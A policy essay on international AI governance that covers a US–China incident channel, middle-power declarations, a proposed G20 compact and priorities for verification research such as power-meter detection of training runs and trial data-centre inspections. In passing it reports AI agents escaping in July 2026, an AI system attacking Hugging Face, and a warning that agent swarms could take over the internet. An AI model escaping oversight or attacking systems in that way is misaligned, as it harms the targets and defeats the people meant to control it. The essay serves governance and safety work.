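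In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would qualify, or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Most governments have no AI department, so US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer asked whom a country should contact when something goes wrong. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that the talks did not cover sales of advanced American chips.

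Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. The Straits Times reported that the leaders were also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

These aims are modest but useful. In July, Hugging Face knew for days that an AI system had attacked it but didn't know whose system it was. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. Shared testing methods might also make common limits easier to negotiate later. But neither measure restricts what a company may train.

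### Middle powers and market access

Finland and Norway have tried to build a coalition without waiting for the two leading powers. In their statement of 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The first signatories came from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, together with the president of the European Commission.

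The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hopes to gather enough support that the United States and China eventually join. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He left the form open, however, to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown, which probably made the statement easier to sign. We can therefore infer little from the signatures about support for limits on training.

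The statement doesn't threaten to close any markets. LaForge and Orr, who proposed making market access conditional on testing and audits, want middle powers to agree on a safety agenda and "red lines" for frontier AI before a summit in Geneva in June 2027. They also suggest sharing test facilities and pooling money for safety research, according to PYMNTS. Britain and Canada have made a small start on this kind of cooperation. Their October partnership provides for exchanges on evaluation methods, and they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, The St Kitts Nevis Observer reports.

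Middle powers depend on the countries they want to influence. Leicht argues that they have little leverage, know less about AI than the United States and China, and risk losing access to American chips and models if they annoy Washington. The American government might also see their proposals as an attempt to catch up. But dependence can also give middle powers a reason to act. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, Manthorpe described a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable model in June. These thinkers urged their governments to respond. Some of those governments may put more effort into building their own models than into safety rules.

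France organised a separate declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, according to a Canadian government list in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

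According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised to develop a common way to evaluate models and publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public database. Developers would build in ways to shut down their models, while governments would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but none of them is on the Canadian list.

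The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had no objection to the text but it would not work without regulators to follow it up. This is another argument for national law, since Canada could make the testing and reporting promises binding on companies in its own market without waiting for the other signatories.

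### The G20 and the UN

The G20 includes the United States, China and most of the larger middle powers. Britain wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the British presidency. Burnham's government has proposed four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
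- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The signing would take place at a summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That may be too late. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts the world can't wait until the summit to act. The British standards due before the Miami meeting could be useful sooner, because national regulators can adopt them without a compact.

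Washington's position is a larger obstacle than the timetable. Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press (2026). *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The compact's principles on transparency and human control may be vague enough for Trump to accept, but persuading him to accept independent checks on American companies would be harder.

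The UN has the widest membership. In 2025 it created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all members can discuss it. Neither body can impose rules on developers. By September 2026 the panel had published its first thematic brief. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and invited experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

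UN work on cyberattacks shows how slow this route can be. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and agreed on 11 norms of state behaviour in 2015. The norms are still voluntary, and attacks on critical infrastructure continue. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column by a technology policy adviser, proposes using the panel and dialogue but giving them deadlines measured in months. It also proposes making a few duties binding from the start, including advance notice of large training runs and incident reports to an international registry.

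China supports a central role for the UN, at least in principle, and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists this proposal alongside China's Global AI Governance Initiative and a 2025 action plan. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reports that Xi said during the September visit that AI should remain "under human control". Burnham uses similar language, but Leicht expects the United States to refuse any Chinese proposal and to distrust countries that follow one. A body that both powers helped design would have a better chance.

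Governments can pursue several of these routes at once. The American–Chinese channel suits urgent warnings, the smaller coalitions can develop tests and use their markets as leverage, and the UN panel can provide evidence that poorer countries trust. Binding limits on frontier training still require the United States and China, so progress elsewhere shouldn't count as progress toward those limits.

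### Will governments ever agree in advance?

Leicht thinks the political conditions for a preventive agreement may never exist. The United States wants little from other countries on AI policy, and verification would require both leading powers to reveal information they consider strategic. Governments also change their minds about AI faster than they can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a minor subject, then nearly failed when AI became politically important and senior leaders reopened earlier compromises. A treaty would probably face several such setbacks.

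Leicht instead expects agreements to be narrow and to follow shocks. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, paused a naval arms race only once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht therefore advises researchers to keep short, separable proposals ready for leaders to use in a crisis. A trigger clause could serve this purpose, because legislators would have debated the stricter duty before they needed it.

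Chatham House similarly suggests that durable governance may emerge only when a crisis makes inaction more politically damaging than cooperation. It also stresses that companies far outspend regulators. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026, whereas Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years.

Both analyses predate the agent escapes of July 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised independent evaluators permanent access to the company's systems on the same terms as employees. He warned that without more investment in safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could plausibly take over the internet within six months to a year. That period ends two months before the Manchester summit. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and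 said a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade was unacceptable.

The leading companies' calls for limits are evidence that at least some companies have become less resistant to them, though some observers suspect that the leading companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. A voluntary slowdown would still need government help. Leicht and Singer explain that the US government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, impose the slowdown on companies that refused to take part, and eventually extend it abroad. They saw little sign that Trump or Congress would do this in time.

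So far, governments have responded to the incidents with declarations, a warning channel and exchanges on testing. This fits Leicht's prediction of narrow, reactive agreements quite well. The claim that middle powers pay little attention to AI now looks out of date, since leaders from 20 countries signed a joint statement within ten weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Singer thinks Beijing's position could also change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

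### What would show each side to be wrong

These positions imply different predictions, some of which governments can check by the end of 2027.

| Position | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Pass national laws first | Countries with strict, well-enforced laws keep suffering serious harm from developers abroad |
| Agree on limits first | A leading country slows its own developers for a year and keeps most of its lead, or its rivals slow down too |
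| Use middle powers' markets | Major developers leave those markets instead of accepting the tests |
| Expect no preventive agreement (Leicht, Chatham House) | The United States and China accept binding limits and inspections without a disaster to force them |
| Reject outside guardrails (Trump) | An American model causes serious harm that independent testing would have prevented, or a foreign model does so despite America's lead |
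| Slow the frontier (Amodei, Altman) | Companies slow down but their safeguards don't improve, or a developer that refused to slow takes the lead |

The sceptics doubt that governments will accept enforceable limits, so a signed Manchester Compact would not refute them if it contained only principles, which are much easier to sign. Their own prediction is hard to test unless they specify in advance how serious a crisis must be, because almost any agreement will follow some incident that they could call a crisis. If the events of July 2026 were serious enough, the lack of a binding agreement by late 2027 would suggest that even a crisis may not produce one.

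## Research that serves regulators and negotiators

Nobody can be sure whether governments will agree on binding limits, so funders do well to favour research that a national regulator can use soon and a treaty would need later. A reliable test for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, would help the EU's AI Office now, and negotiators would need the same test if they ever wrote a limit based on it. Scher and Thiergart make a similar argument about verification methods, many of which suit both domestic and international rules.

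A funder can also use the rule to turn projects down. One proposal would let a large training run start only after several governments had approved it with cryptographic signatures. Ansari found that nobody had built a prototype and that the idea would mainly be useful in a treaty, so funding it can wait.

The table ranks seven lines of research by this rule. The last column gives a suggested result that would complete each one, because a project without a defined endpoint can keep spending money indefinitely.

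| Research | Question | Use to a regulator | Use to a treaty | Done when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common incident format | What counts as an incident, and what must a report contain? | Reports it can compare | Warnings that every member can read | Regulators from five countries classify the same 20 past cases and agree on at least 18 |
| 2. Repeatable evaluations | Do separate teams get the same result for the same model? | Results that survive a company's challenge | A limit that means the same everywhere | Three institutes test a new model separately, and their scores agree within the margin of error |
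| 3. Model implementing laws | What text turns an agreed duty into national law? | A bill ready to adapt | Faster, more uniform adoption | Two countries with different legal systems pass it with the main duties intact |
| 4. Error rates for power meters | How often does a meter miss training or raise a false alarm? | A check on what data centres report | Evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty | A real data centre yields published error rates while an independent team tries to hide training |
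| 5. Trial inspections | Can inspectors confirm a claim without learning trade secrets? | Safer audits | Access that rivals might accept | Inspectors find planted violations but can't obtain planted secrets |
| 6. Relocation studies | Do strict rules make companies move? | A better estimate of a rule's cost | A guide to which duties need a treaty | Two teams reach similar estimates from different data |
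| 7. Tamper-evident hardware | Can a chip's owner alter its records without leaving traces? | Little for several years | Less need for permanent inspectors | Outside laboratories attack finished devices, and inspectors detect every attack |

### Research that mostly needs people

A common incident format comes first because regulators already receive reports and need no new equipment to compare them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that a shared definition of an AI incident could make national monitoring systems compatible. Governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before a company reports it, and which authorities see which details. Existing public databases, including one run by the OECD, rely on news articles and so miss incidents that companies keep quiet.

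Researchers could test a draft form using the attack on Hugging Face, filling in one copy for each company with what that company knew on each day. They could then see whether a regulator with both forms would have connected them.

The national institutes have already measured how much evaluation scores for one model can differ between teams, and their network is writing shared guidance. Britain has added a Centre for AI Measurement with £10.5 million of government money, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, leads it. Measurement institutes have long sent identical samples to several laboratories to find out why their results differ, and AI evaluation needs a similar routine.

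Money is the obvious constraint in the United States. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, put the operating budget of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at $15 million and its needs at $84 million a year or more. The $84 million, which IFP compares to the price of one F-35 fighter jet, covers all of CAISI's work on AI readiness under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, not only evaluations.

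A model implementing law is a draft statute that any country can adapt. It would define the duty, give a regulator the power to enforce it, and let that regulator send reports abroad. Researchers have written several draft treaties, but the matching national laws seem to have received much less attention. A few lawyers could probably draft a model law in months, but getting parliaments to pass it is harder. The OPCW offers its members a kit for writing chemical weapons legislation, yet many of their laws stayed incomplete for more than twenty years. A funder should therefore budget for advising governments as well as for drafting.

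Studies of whether companies move to escape rules would also be cheap, and researchers could use new laws in New York and Illinois to do them. They could record where developers hire, train models and build data centres before and after the laws take effect, and compare companies above and below the $500 million revenue line. There are too few frontier developers to draw firm conclusions about moves, but launch dates would provide many more observations because each company releases several models in dozens of countries. A country can go further alone if strict rules only delay launches, but a duty that makes companies move their laboratories probably needs an international agreement.

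### Research that needs chips

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since reported such rates. In a large training run, many chips switch together between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The researchers simulated this pattern and wrote software to detect it in five-minute recordings. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training and raised false alarms in 1% of recordings.

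That false-alarm rate is too high for constant monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers combined the evidence over a whole day, after which the software wrongly flagged only 3 of 2,000 honest simulated days. It also caught 87% of runs under the most effective disguise they found. That disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result in a small training experiment. But in about one run in eight, the evidence did not build up over time, so monitoring for longer would not have helped.

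All the detection rates come from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues plan a test on real hardware but don't yet have the equipment, so a company or government could help greatly by lending them a data centre. The test should include legitimate work with a similar rhythm, such as processing documents in bulk, because the software detects the rhythm but can't identify its cause.

Trial inspections have begun on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that copies network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs work to check it. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site where a government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Funders should insist on similar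 independence elsewhere, since a company that sells verification has a reason to report that it works.

The next trials should take place in a full-sized data centre, because Cankaya and colleagues intend their traffic-recording device for sites with 100,000 chips or more. Trials should test people as well as equipment. For example, a company could hide a false declaration in its records while some of the people playing inspectors tried to steal a planted secret. Illinois has reason to arrange such trials soon, because independent auditors will need access to large frontier developers from 2028.

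Tamper-evident hardware ranks last because no regulator can use it soon, although a treaty may eventually need it badly. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take about 4 more years to deploy enough of them. Nobody has yet manufactured either of the two designs Ansari treats as starting points, or tested them against physical attacks. One would spread 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors:

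10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors

Nvidia's H100 has 8 × 10¹⁰ transistors, so the blocks would add at most about 0.5% to that number. Ansari suspects the blocks would need more transistors once designers added protection against known attacks.

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of secure hardware in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that without a retrofit, older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. A funder who can afford only one hardware project should probably choose the retrofit.

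Some problems are harder to rank because researchers are still working out what to test. Koopmanschap and Barten found that proposals for AI agreements focus mainly on known data centres and less on the harder task of finding hidden ones. Ansari found almost no work on governing the compute that models use after training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with rules that restrict research.

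### Programmes and funders

Britain's government funds several related programmes, though mainly for other purposes. ARIA, its agency for ambitious research, has nearly £50 million for Scaling Trust, which aims to let AI agents negotiate with and verify one another securely. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £100,000 to £3 million per team and quarterly reviews of applications. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* includes a track on "cyber-physical trust primitives", so a proposal for a meter that two parties could both rely on despite distrusting each other might fit.

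The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. It has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and has made grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

Governments also fund research according to what they expect to be politically feasible. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* explains that the agency had hoped for international consensus on a "gatekeeper" process for AI systems, but decided that timely agreement had become less likely and turned to helping society withstand AI-related harm. This was a reasonable choice for one agency, but if every funder made it, the tools for an agreement would not exist when a crisis made leaders want one.

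The most detailed plan in the United States is still a set of recommendations. In August 2026, IFP proposed that CAISI and industry lead an AI Verification Consortium to provide shared hardware for testing and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Philanthropists would pay for prizes, and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation would start their own research programmes.

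Private funders offer smaller amounts. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, offered a total of $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months, an average of about $617,000 each, for work ranging from engineering to advocacy. Coefficient Giving, another large funder, expects to open more calls on AI governance but has not decided when.

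A few hundred thousand dollars would probably pay for an incident-reporting format, a model law or a relocation study. A few million might cover a realistic power-meter test or a trial inspection. A verifiable data centre needs the resources of a government or a very large company.

### What rival states can study together

The United States and the Soviet Union studied verification together before they trusted each other. In their Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. A treaty limiting the size of such tests had been signed in 1974 but took effect only in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control.

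They identify four risks of joint AI safety research: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or let a rival plant a hidden flaw. Of the four areas they compare, they consider verification methods and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and model evaluations. A method for measuring how much compute a training run used probably wouldn't improve anyone's models. But evaluations for biological or nuclear risks can involve classified knowledge, and either side could misuse shared computing facilities.

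Verification research carries risks. Inspectors who help develop a method may learn how a data centre protects itself, and a partner could build in a back door that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. The Open Skies Treaty offers another safeguard. It let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

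American and Chinese engineers could follow both examples by testing a power meter on older chips running a model anyone can download, so neither side would need to show the other its best chips or models. The researchers would still have to check their partners against sanctions lists and export rules, but collaboration would not be new. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most of the American researchers' papers have no foreign co-author.

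Governments could start with a regular dialogue that involves no negotiation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes one in which the two countries share how they assess and reduce particular risks. IFP wants the existing American–Chinese dialogue to also prepare verification measures.

### The deadline set by chip manufacturing

Hardware research has a time limit because its usefulness depends on only a few companies making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Governments that wanted a security feature in every new AI chip would therefore need to regulate only a few companies. If many countries made such chips, one country could sell versions without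 the feature.

Ansari expects this opportunity to close in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. If development began in January 2027, the published estimates would give:

Fastest: 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 years, or mid-2032

Slowest: 4 + 4 = 8 years, or the start of 2035

The hardware would be ready in time under the optimistic scenario but probably too late under the pessimistic one. Anyone who wants it in a treaty therefore has to fund its development now, even though it ranks last for usefulness to regulators.

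The closing dates are much less certain than the argument behind them. Ansari cites one assessment that puts China generations behind in important parts of chip-making, and another that finds its chips approaching recent Western designs. A third study suggests that very strict export controls could speed up the growth of a rival's own chip industry, so governments that push their leverage too far may lose it sooner. Concentration would also matter less if China joined a treaty, because China could then require its own factories to include the same features.

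The hardware may not be ready in time. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate their companies' research by 2028. If they are right, the first agreement would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres.

Better monitoring would remain valuable after an agreement began. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries whose data centres keep growing. With more compute, a country that secretly resumed development would reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the trailing country's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under 6 after two years. Deterring a secret restart takes more and more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

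| Scenario in Gan's model | How long both countries gain from the pause |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 18.9 months |
| Both also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

The figures come from assumed payoffs, so they don't predict how long a real pause would last. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring adds about 13 months, roughly twice as much as the safety research adds, though Gan doesn't estimate what either improvement would cost. The model was built to examine the five-year pause proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, but even its longest result is well short of five years.

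### Surveillance, control and delay

The same tools could be used to control people and countries. Ansari warns that an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry, and that leading AI companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors and academic researchers. Chips that someone can switch off remotely would give the most power to the states that produce them, above all the United States. Governments abroad have had more reason to worry about this since their countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

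One proposed safeguard is to require approval from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments before anyone can use a remote off-switch for chips. Ansari found no detailed design for this. Designers could also publish the plans for a chip's security processor so that other countries can look for back doors. Amodo recommends that the parties agree in advance on a narrow set of claims to check, and keep model weights, customer data and everything else private. A funder can go further by paying for devices that record what chips do but not for remote off-switches. This would give up a means of enforcement, but countries that import chips would have less to fear from the devices.

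Who sponsors verification research also affects whether other governments trust the resulting tools. IFP recommends such research alongside tighter chip controls and measures to extend America's lead. An American official may see these as complementary, but a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the verification tools serve the same purpose as the controls. Joint development, or funding from several countries, would make it easier to address that suspicion.

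The promise of better technology can also become an excuse for delay. Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that depend on mechanisms nobody has built, but says work on common standards for chip registries, customer checks and hardware security should begin now. The advice about laws is sensible, but opponents of regulation could easily quote it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions. It says that verifying some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would need major investment first.

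Legislators can make delay less attractive by writing a fallback into the law. For example, a law could require large data centres to admit inspectors every month from 2028, and reduce the visits to two a year once a site had installed an approved meter. Companies would have a reason to help finish the meter, and the regulator could start inspecting before it was ready.
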